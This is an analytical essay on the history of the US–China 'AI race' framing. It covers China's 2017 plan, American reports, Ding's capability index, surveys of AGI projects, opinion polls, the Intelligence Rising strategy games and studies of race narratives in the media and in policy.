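*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) includes the translators' own readings of the plan. Rogier Creemers compared it to a child's list for Santa, with many wishes and little explanation of how to fulfil them beyond spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. He called it an error to see the plan merely as a "ploy for world domination", because military strength was one goal among others, such as controlling healthcare costs in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the plan reflected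 the efforts of a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant.

The fourth translator, Elsa Kania, was more impressed. She thought the plan was detailed and well funded, and that China might surpass the United States. A reader could therefore understand the plan correctly and still be alarmed by it.

China's plan alarmed many people. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited it as proof that China threatened to overtake America, and senior American officers used it as evidence that their country was falling behind, according to *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's site. In the same month, CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) complained that accounts of China's rise in AI were often "hyped and sensationalized".

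### Putin's remark and the reports in Washington

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing (2019) placed the remark between the Chinese plan and the US National Defense Strategy of January 2018, and presented it as a public announcement of Russia's intent to pursue AI. CNAS (2018) also paired it with the Chinese plan. Presenting the two together makes it hard to see that the Chinese plan was a government programme with budgets and deadlines, while Putin's remark was a comment at a school event.

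Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the first major American report of the period, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It was not a reply to the State Council's plan, which was released two days after Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017) announced the report's publication on 18 July. Yet by August Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* (2017) was introducing it as advice on how to respond while adversaries, "namely China", invested in AI.

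Allen and Chan looked at four earlier technologies and proposed three goals: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing catastrophic risk. The first and third can conflict, as the race models describe, because keeping a lead may require hurrying. They also wrote that superintelligence might threaten humanity's existence, which they called "speculative but plausible". The Washington Times (2017) quoted this warning alongside mentions of robot assassins and driverless car bombs.

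Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a 2018 defence bill. Schmidt chaired its 15 members, who came from technology companies, universities and national security. The commission's main finding in its March 2021 final report, as given in the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, was that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." According to the *Final Report Executive Summary*, the government was not organising or investing to win against "a committed competitor". The commissioners also stated that China's progress "should concern all Americans" (Washington Times, 2021).

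The NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) addresses safety, with chapters on the risks of autonomous weapons and on how to establish justified confidence in AI systems. But the commissioners wanted reliable systems as part of a national effort to win. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended more trust and shared aims among closely matched rivals. With a rival close behind, the commissioners instead recommended spending more. They wanted five times as much money for AI at the Pentagon, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

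### Ding's measurements

Ding tried to measure how close the rival was. His report, written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, divides a country's AI potential into four drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he looked for figures that gave a country's share of the world total. He averaged the figures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

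| Driver | What Ding counted | China, % | US, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor sales; funding for makers of one kind of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Overall index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

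China had about half of America's potential by this measure, and led only in data. Some people thought data mattered most, including Qi Lu, chief operating officer of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Ding calculated that data would need more than four times the weight of each other driver for the two countries to score equally. On his figures, the required weight is about 5.25, because China's 14.5-point lead in data would then grow to about 76 points, equal to its total deficit in the other three drivers.

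Ding called the index a first attempt, and some of the measures are weak. The figure for American mobile users, 416.7 million, is larger than the country's population, so it must be a count of subscriptions, which are a poor measure of how much useful data a company can collect. The funding figures also depend heavily on the period. Chinese companies received 6.6 per cent of the world's AI investment from 2012 to 2016, but Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of start-up funding in 2017. Still, the numbers would have to be very different to show that China was ahead.

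Ding set out to correct four misconceptions, including the ideas that China was winning and that Chinese planning began with the State Council's plan in July 2017. The central government had issued a three-year AI plan in 2016, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council released its plan. The central government also didn't direct everything. Ministries fought over who would control AI policy, 15 government offices were eventually given a part in carrying out the State Council's plan, and private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent did much of the research.

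The last misconception was that nobody in China discussed AI safety. Researchers at Tencent and a government institute had written a book that examined the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations". But Ding's evidence is mixed, because only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference worked for a Chinese institution, and the Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme funded no research at Chinese institutions. Western researchers who hoped for a treaty with China therefore had few Chinese colleagues to discuss it with.

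Some prominent Chinese people also worried about an AI race. CNAS (2019) reports that Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, feared global competition over AI could lead to war. It concludes that most of China's leaders considered more military use of AI inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively.

### Counting projects instead of countries

Ding's index covers all kinds of AI, most of which have nothing to do with superintelligence. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) looked for projects that were trying to build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. For this survey, the first of its kind, he searched published material and recorded each project's location, size, stated goals and work on safety.

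Baum found 45 projects to build general AI. Most were in the United States, and almost all the rest, including every large one, were in countries allied with it. So in November 2017, while newspapers were writing about a race with China, the known projects were mainly competing with others in the United States and its allies. Baum thought this concentration could make policy simpler.

He warned that the count of 45 was a minimum and that organisations may not describe themselves accurately. Most corporate projects, for example, did not list profit among their goals. A secret government project would not have appeared in the count, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about a new Manhattan Project.

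*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 projects across 37 countries, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. It included many projects that the first survey had missed, so the increase does not measure growth in the number of projects.

Neither total can be used as the number of teams in the 2013 race model. With 45 equal teams, maximum enmity and a µ of 1, the no-information version of that model gives a 98 per cent chance of disaster. But the model assumes that every team has a real chance of winning, and a small university group did not have the same chance as DeepMind. The relevant number is how many projects are close to the front, and counting them requires some measure of what their systems can do.

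### The gap in 2026

Analysts can now compare the systems themselves using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one scale. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, found in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model seven points behind the leader is about six months behind.

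In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind. That is a close race in the terms of the 2013 model, and the gap is far shorter than the leads of three to eight years that Shulman and Armstrong found between the first nuclear powers.

The real gap between American and Chinese models may differ from the gap between their public ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they sell. China's progress may also depend partly on America's, because some Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*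 (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies may find it easier to stay close behind American ones than to overtake them.

Transformer reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. It also reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and never mentions general AI. The country's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. Measuring a lead in months makes sense only if both countries have the same goal, and Ding warned in 2018 that China might define winning differently.

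### People who belonged to both groups

Allen and Chan wrote their 2017 report for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, who had earlier researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute. His background helps explain why an American intelligence study listed catastrophic risk alongside technological leadership.

In January 2019 Matheny became the first director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Daniels and Chang's *National Power After AI* (2021), a CSET report, describes the center's purpose as studying the effects of new technology on security and preparing policymakers, analysts and diplomats. Open Philanthropy funded the center's launch with $55 million, far more than it had promised the Oxford institute the year before. Zwetsloot, who had compiled the Yale reading list, joined CSET. So did Helen Toner,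 who had worked at Open Philanthropy and commented on Ding's report. Matheny also served on Schmidt's commission and later moved to the White House.

Transformer, which traces these careers, gets most of its money from the same funder and discloses this. Its article is critical of the network, so the funding does not seem to have softened the coverage.

CSET gave officials some means of checking alarming claims. It published English versions of Chinese documents, including the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* of 2016, which shows that Beijing had started before Washington came to fear AI. Its researchers also estimated in 2021 that China's armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and found that most of their AI equipment suppliers were private companies set up after 2010. Ding presented his views to a congressional commission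 on trade and security with China, and said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* that the anxiety might be overblown.

Existential-risk researchers also moved towards security policy. Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a report on coordination between great powers, lists Armstrong and Baum among its workshop participants, along with people from MIRI and Cambridge.

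In June 2018 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published an essay called *AI Nationalism*. He predicted that as AI became more important to economies and armies, governments would protect their own AI companies, block foreign takeovers and limit the movement of skilled people. He also expected progress in machine learning to speed up an arms race. He asked whether Britain would have been better off if DeepMind had stayed independent instead of selling itself to Google. Because his argument depended only on ordinary economic rivalry, and not on an intelligence explosion or a hostile China, it was easy for governments to accept.

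### Did 2017 create the framing?

The argument about AI races predates the Chinese plan of July 2017. Shulman and Armstrong had set out nearly all of it in 2011, Dafoe's group began at Yale in 2016, and the Asilomar conference adopted its principle on race avoidance six months before the plan. The Pentagon's concern about Chinese military AI also predated the plan.

The Oxford research programme and the Chinese plan were both partly responses to AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The victory persuaded Dafoe that he could not wait. According to Ding, two professors who advised on the State Council's plan called it a "Sputnik moment" that made Chinese officials reconsider their AI strategy at once.

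The two governments were also responding to each other. Ding reports that the Chinese armed forces increased their investment in AI after Hagel announced his strategy. Some analysts saw similarities between China's 2017 plan and three reports on AI from President Obama's administration. In November 2017, Schmidt and Work urged Washington to answer the Chinese plan with a strategy of its own. This looks like a security dilemma, but Ding warns that American analysts may be too ready to assume Chinese officials interpret events as Americans would.

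After 2017 the argument had a much larger audience in Washington, and the opponent was now identified as China, whereas most early texts had referred to "teams" or "powers". The US defence strategy, Schmidt's commission and CSET all came within 18 months of the plan, and Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017. This timing suggests that the plan helped cause the change, but it is unclear how much, because the two countries were also in a trade dispute and AI was improving quickly enough to attract attention by itself.

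The new audience also changed the argument. Early writers had worried that a rival might win and that a winner who rushed might lose control of its AI. Allen and Chan still covered both risks. By 2021, Schmidt's commission had made the risk of losing to China its main message, the kind of emphasis Brundage had warned newcomers against in 2017.

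## Surveys, survey experiments and strategy games

Ding and Baum had counted chips, companies and projects. How a race goes also depends on what people believe and how they behave under pressure, so early governance researchers borrowed methods from social science: opinion polls, experiments inside polls, expert forecasts and role-playing exercises like those armies use.

### American opinion in 2018

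*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that the polling firm YouGov conducted from 6 to 14 June 2018, two months before Dafoe released his research agenda. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and matched them down to 2,000 by gender, age, race and education, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance and published the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

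In the best-known result, 82 per cent agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, while 6 per cent disagreed. But the statement does not specify who should manage the technology or what they should prevent, so almost anyone could accept it.

In a more informative question, respondents rated from 0 to 3 how important it was for governments and companies to manage each of 13 specific problems. The averages ranged from 2.47 to 2.62, with data privacy highest. A US–China arms race scored 2.52, and came eighth when Zhang and Dafoe multiplied importance by the perceived chance of it affecting many people around the world. Failures of critical AI systems, which the questionnaire described as possibly killing a tenth of humanity or more, came last. The public therefore gave no special priority to the dangers that had given rise to AI governance, and popular demand is a poor explanation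 for the field's growth.

Half the respondents rated American AI research, and about 46 per cent of them called it above average or the best in the world. The other half rated Chinese AI research, and 53 per cent of them said the same. That same year, Ding had estimated China's AI potential at about half of America's.

### An experiment with four messages

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether arguments about a race change people's minds. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A quarter of the sample, the control group, read nothing more. The others read one of three further passages:

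- The nationalist passage reported calls for much more American investment, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk passage warned that both countries might rush out military systems they did not understand, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity passage gave the same warning about rushed systems, but quoted Stephen Hawking on AI as a possible catastrophe that good management could turn to the good of the world.

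Respondents then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if America lost some of its advantages as a result.

| Message | More military AI: agree / disagree, % | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49 / 14 | 49 / 16 |
| Nationalist | 48 / 17 | 46 / 19 |
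| War risk | 46 / 20 | 50 / 16 |
| Common humanity | 50 / 13 | 51 / 15 |

Only the war-risk passage had a measurable effect, which was to reduce support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27 per cent fall in agreement, but their tables imply a modest change in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. None of the passages measurably changed support for cooperation, and the nationalist one did not increase support for military investment.

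The common-humanity passage had no effect, which is odd because it contained the same warning as the war-risk passage. Musk's words may have made the difference, or the one positive result may have been due to chance. Testing three messages on two policies gave six comparisons. If these were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be about one in four.

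Even the control group had read about an arms race. The experiment therefore also cannot show how people who read about a race differ from people who did not, which is the comparison that matters most for the history of the framing.

Most respondents did not treat the two policies as opposites, and their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing longer messages to explain that military investment could make cooperation less likely. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, respondents gave the United States and China a 48 per cent chance of cooperating to keep AI in line with human values, and a 40 per cent chance of cooperating to prevent abusive surveillance.

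### Polls in 2025 and 2026

More Americans still think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is, although the strongest public models are American. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent said China was more advanced and 12 per cent said the United States was. Forty-three per cent thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats.

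RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. Much of the difference between this and Pew's lower figure comes from the scales. Pew's figure rises to 77 per cent if it includes the 34 per cent who called leadership "somewhat important".

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

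As in 2018, those respondents could support both aims. When pollsters make people choose between them, the answer depends on the wording. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. By contrast, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead.

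Distrust is another obstacle to a treaty. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a partisan group, 74 per cent of Americans said they did not trust China's leaders to keep an agreement limiting AI.

Zhang and Dafoe had hoped to survey Chinese respondents too. Evidence from China is still thin. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities. Four in five thought AI would do more good than harm. These students may one day advise the government, but they are not representative of the Chinese public.

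### Expert forecasts as an argument for urgency

Governance researchers surveyed AI researchers to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues (2017) asked them when machines would do every task better than people. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2061.

That is a long way off, so the case for urgency relied on the earlier part of the forecast. The 10 per cent chance within a decade that Dafoe's agenda cited is enough to justify starting early if institutions take decades to build. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) used the same survey in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* to show that experts disagreed, and argued that decision-makers must prepare in case the change comes within decades. Because this reasoning does not depend on a particular date, a survey could have refuted it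 only by showing that experts were nearly certain the technology was far off.

The public expected advanced AI much sooner. When Zhang and Dafoe combined their respondents' forecasts in the same way, they got a 50 per cent chance by 2026, though for a somewhat easier milestone.

Later rounds kept most of the questions. *2022 AI expert survey results* gives 2059 as the date for a 50 per cent chance, only two years earlier than before, although the wait had shrunk from 45 years to 37. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put nearly identical questions to 2,778 researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls this the largest survey of its kind to date. These rounds were years apart, but *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a panel that asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters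 for their views every month.

Experts and the public also differed on whom to trust. In 2018 the American public trusted university researchers and the US military most, and put the United Nations near the bottom. Dafoe and colleagues later surveyed 524 AI researchers, who placed high trust in international and scientific organisations.

### How *Intelligence Rising* works

In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out a role-play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin of Cambridge. Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed it, and in 2019 a larger group at the institute helped them turn it into a structured game, *Intelligence Rising*.

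The early sessions had few rules. In one, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Their game ended in 2035 with 17.1 per cent unemployment, a universal basic income and a Chinese plan for a city on Mars. Someone had also built artificial general intelligence, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

In the structured version, four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses two policy actions in its own words, such as proposing a treaty or bribing a rival's engineers. Each team also divides its research capacity among technologies on a chart, where earlier discoveries unlock later ones. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices,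 and may keep some of their own secret.

A facilitator decides what happens by considering each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power, and often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology on the chart is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a final roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

### What the players did

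*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, while putting most of their research into making AI more capable. Companies usually sided with their home governments, and in quite a few games the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

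Few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke those agreements. In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the choice of delaying a finished system because of imminent safety concerns, but no team took it.

Games went better when governments cooperated, or when players paused development before reaching the most advanced systems. Avin and colleagues had reported in 2019 that agreements were easier to reach if cooperation began early, or if an accident or a dangerous project alarmed everyone. Perhaps players can accept restraint while the most advanced systems are still distant, but not once they have them.

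The players' refusal to delay is the most striking result, because many of them already knew about AI risk and might have been more cautious than real executives. But they also had victory conditions to meet, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Sessions averaged four or five hours, too short for a damaged reputation to have lasting consequences.

Other results came more from the rules. Governments usually reacted late, which is unsurprising because the designers had companies race ahead unless governments acted early. After a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given players the idea.

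The same three people helped design the game, refereed it and wrote up what they remembered, with a fourth author leading their discussions. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI or AI governance, and five took place at effective altruism conferences. Most players were European or American, so their portrayal of China as at least as careful as the United States is evidence of how they saw China. The games also had no control group, such as similar players who followed the same rules but gained nothing by finishing first.

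Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits and ask other teams to build their own games. Role-play has had some success as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions better than people who only imagined themselves in the roles. Researchers could check those predictions against the outcomes, but they can't yet do that for a race to build the most advanced AI.

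### Comparing the games and surveys with the formal models

In both the games and the 2013 race model, competitors who know the danger may still neglect safety. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both came from the Future of Humanity Institute and people associated with it, and the game's designers started from the idea of a race.

In the 2013 model, a team that is far behind gives up, but in the strategy games it often stole the leader's work or attacked. This behavior is closer to Katzke and Futerman's argument that a rival has reason to strike before a superintelligence project finishes, and it makes a long lead look less safe than in the 2013 model. In the games, several teams also often finished in the same turn, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone.

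The games give some support to both sides of the modellers' argument about secrecy. Companies raced when research was public, as the 2013 warning about information would suggest, but secret projects also undermined agreements, as Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict. Nobody has run matched open and secret games to find out which effect is larger.

In most of the models, each side chooses between racing and restraint, but the surveys show that many Americans want their government to compete and cooperate at once. A government that follows public opinion could fund military AI and negotiate limits on it in the same year, and its rival would have to guess which policy was sincere.

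Like the models, *Intelligence Rising* assumes a trade-off between speed and safety, because players must divide limited research capacity between safety research and developing more powerful AI.

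## Studies of the race narrative and of the community behind it

The survey experiment and the strategy games both started from the idea of an AI race. Some researchers have instead studied the idea itself, counting how often it appears in newspapers and speeches and asking who gains from it. Others have studied the people who wrote about AI risk and how they came to agree with one another.

### Counting races in the news

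*Contending Frames* (2021) is a study by Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at CSET, the Washington research center that Matheny had founded. They searched 7.9 million English-language articles in American news sources from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They looked in these for four *frames*, which are recurring ways of describing a subject that suggest what matters about it. The Competition frame describes AI development as a race between countries or companies.

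| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020, % | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3 | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5 | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6 | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2 | 2015 |

In 2020 the Competition frame appeared about as often as the other three frames combined, but only one AI article in 77 used it. More than 95 per cent of articles used none of the four frames. Many were financial reports or product advertisements.

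The number of articles about a race grew mainly because the number of articles about AI grew. As a share of AI coverage, the Competition frame peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan that alarmed Washington. That timing is evidence against the view that the plan created the race story. But the Future of Life Institute also published its letter on autonomous weapons in 2015, warning of an arms race, so some of the articles behind the peak may have been about those weapons.

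The counting method was rough. Imbrie and colleagues searched for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "Sputnik", "rivalry", "battle" and "arms race", so they counted companies competing for customers along with countries competing for military power. Three services that distribute corporate press releases supplied 509 of the 1,702 matches. When the researchers read a sample of 250 articles the search had not matched, they found six that used one of the frames. At that rate the search missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as it found, though the sample is too small to give a reliable figure. The database also lacked *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

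Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign-policy publications took up the race narrative between 2012 and 2015 and that general readers may have picked it up from them. The evidence is weak because it comes from comparing the large count with an earlier one, CSET's *Mainframes*, which included Reuters, a general news agency, alongside *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*.

Donald Trump appeared most often in the articles that used the Competition frame. AI companies accounted for 36 per cent of the organisations mentioned and universities for less than 6 per cent. Any influence that Bostrom, Dafoe and their colleagues had did not come from newspapers quoting them about a race.

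### What speakers use the race for

*Mainframes* also recorded why each article mentioned a race. Most did so to explain the state of the world, but a growing share urged a change or criticised the idea of a race. The people who invoked a race to urge a change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad.

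Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* (2024) compared 300,000 words on AI by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the European Union, Britain and the United States. One of the four main frames was the "Journey-Race". Stone found that industry speakers chose their frames deliberately while campaigners for safer or fairer AI did not, and concluded that the public comes to see AI as the industry does. A sample of texts can show that companies and the public talk alike, but not which learned it from the other. In *Narrative Frames* (2026), Stone also criticizes studies of political metaphor for defining their terms inconsistently, which is a good reason not to compare Stone's results directly with those of Imbrie and colleagues.

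The race narrative also competes with other ways of talking about AI. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) names geopolitics as one of three prominent frames in American AI policy, alongside economics and ethics. Speakers often combine these frames. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes what it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. One chief executive cautioned senators against adopting the Chinese approach. Senator Chris Coons asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy, which is both an ethical and a geopolitical concern.

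Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, said in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) that "the competition itself is real" but that people use the race narrative to "unlock" other policies. He thought those policies should be judged on their own merits.

### Whether "race" is the right word

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, argued that the rhetoric of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because a government that believes it must win has less patience for safety questions and less reason to talk to its rival. In *AGI*, a 2019 talk about racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh began with Putin's remark and the Chinese plan, then divided "the race" into contests over researchers, business applications, new markets and military uses. Some of these are ordinary competition, which Ó hÉigeartaigh noted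 can drive innovation.

Scharre objects to the term "arms race" more narrowly, on the grounds that defence spending does not fit the definition, but he too thinks that believing in a race is dangerous. By early 2020 there were published articles on both sides of the dispute over the term. The notes to *Mainframes* list articles by Heather Roff and by Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal against calling AI an arms race, and one by Crispin Rovere in favour.

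The Intercept (2019) raised a different objection, that nobody had said how America would "beat" China, or at what. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make this argument at greater length. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but they argue that competition in AI has no such finish. The only lasting victory would be to disable the other country permanently, and they think officials who want this should admit it.

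Arbel and Tokson also argue that developing AI faster can help competitors who are behind. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and experience that are hard to copy.

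This is a good argument against expecting to win, but a weaker one against the fear of haste. Firms that must stay ahead indefinitely still have reason to hurry, and in the 2013 race model the danger is greatest when the competitors are close. The argument also fails if an intelligence explosion is fast enough. Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improving AI would give a lasting lead only if the gains grew exponentially, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise argues that superintelligence may arrive but is unlikely to bring a decisive strategic advantage, since Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely.

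Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, addresses the obvious objection to these arguments, that the people involved say they are racing and are plainly going fast. Grace accepts that they are, but argues that going fast may not be in their interest, even if they care only about themselves. Companies could therefore be racing without facing the payoffs of an arms race. This is another version of the disagreement over whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

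### The case that companies oversold a race with China

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, according to passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The fiction in the title is therefore the claim that the United States and China are already racing for that lasting advantage, not the idea that such a race could matter.

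In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, written for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect artificial general intelligence soon, and that its leaders have not made it a national target. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step that a serious state project would need. The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence translates more directly as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a technology useful in many industries rather than a machine that ends the race.

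China's companies fit this account less well than its government does. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence, though with much less money than their American rivals. Published plans also cannot rule out a secret project, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition over AI between China and the United States inevitable for now. But a year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also concluded that the Chinese government does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

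A 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examines who spread the race narrative, and one of those co-authors summarises the evidence in an article for Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors when they questioned him about a privacy scandal at Facebook. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

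These examples show that people with money at stake told the story early and often. They don't show that the companies started it or that it is false, since people can profit from a true warning, and Transformer grants that some of these people believe it. The researchers looked for executives who invoked China. Measuring those executives' influence would also require knowing how often they used other arguments and how often officials raised China first. Generals have their own reasons to watch a rival, and Robert Work was worried about Chinese military AI when he set up Project Maven in April 2017.

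Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the race to artificial general intelligence is real but that American companies are running it against each other. Arbel and Tokson note a visible sign of this competition, which is that the leading laboratories trade places in the rankings almost monthly. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, the companies that warn of a race do face pressure to hurry, but they name the wrong opponent. The American government could then regulate all of the main competitors by itself.

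### Can talk of a race start one?

Arbel and Tokson call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. If Washington spends more because it thinks it is in a race, Beijing sees the spending as a threat and responds, and Washington takes the response as proof of the race. Paul Triolo, who helped translate China's 2017 plan, warns in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that the idea of a winner-takes-all contest dominates thinking in Washington and makes a conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

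O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes a second route, in which the prediction of superintelligence comes true because it attracts resources. When superintelligence seems near, investors fund companies that promise it, researchers join those companies, and other approaches to AI are left without money or researchers.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether talk of a race causes competition or only reports it, because the two will rise together either way. Even when the talk comes first, it may come from people who correctly saw the race coming. The most useful cases are those in which people are wrong about their rivals. If a government speeds up to match a foreign programme that does not exist, the cause is its belief. The missile race of the 1950s was partly such a case, because American officials wrongly thought they were behind.

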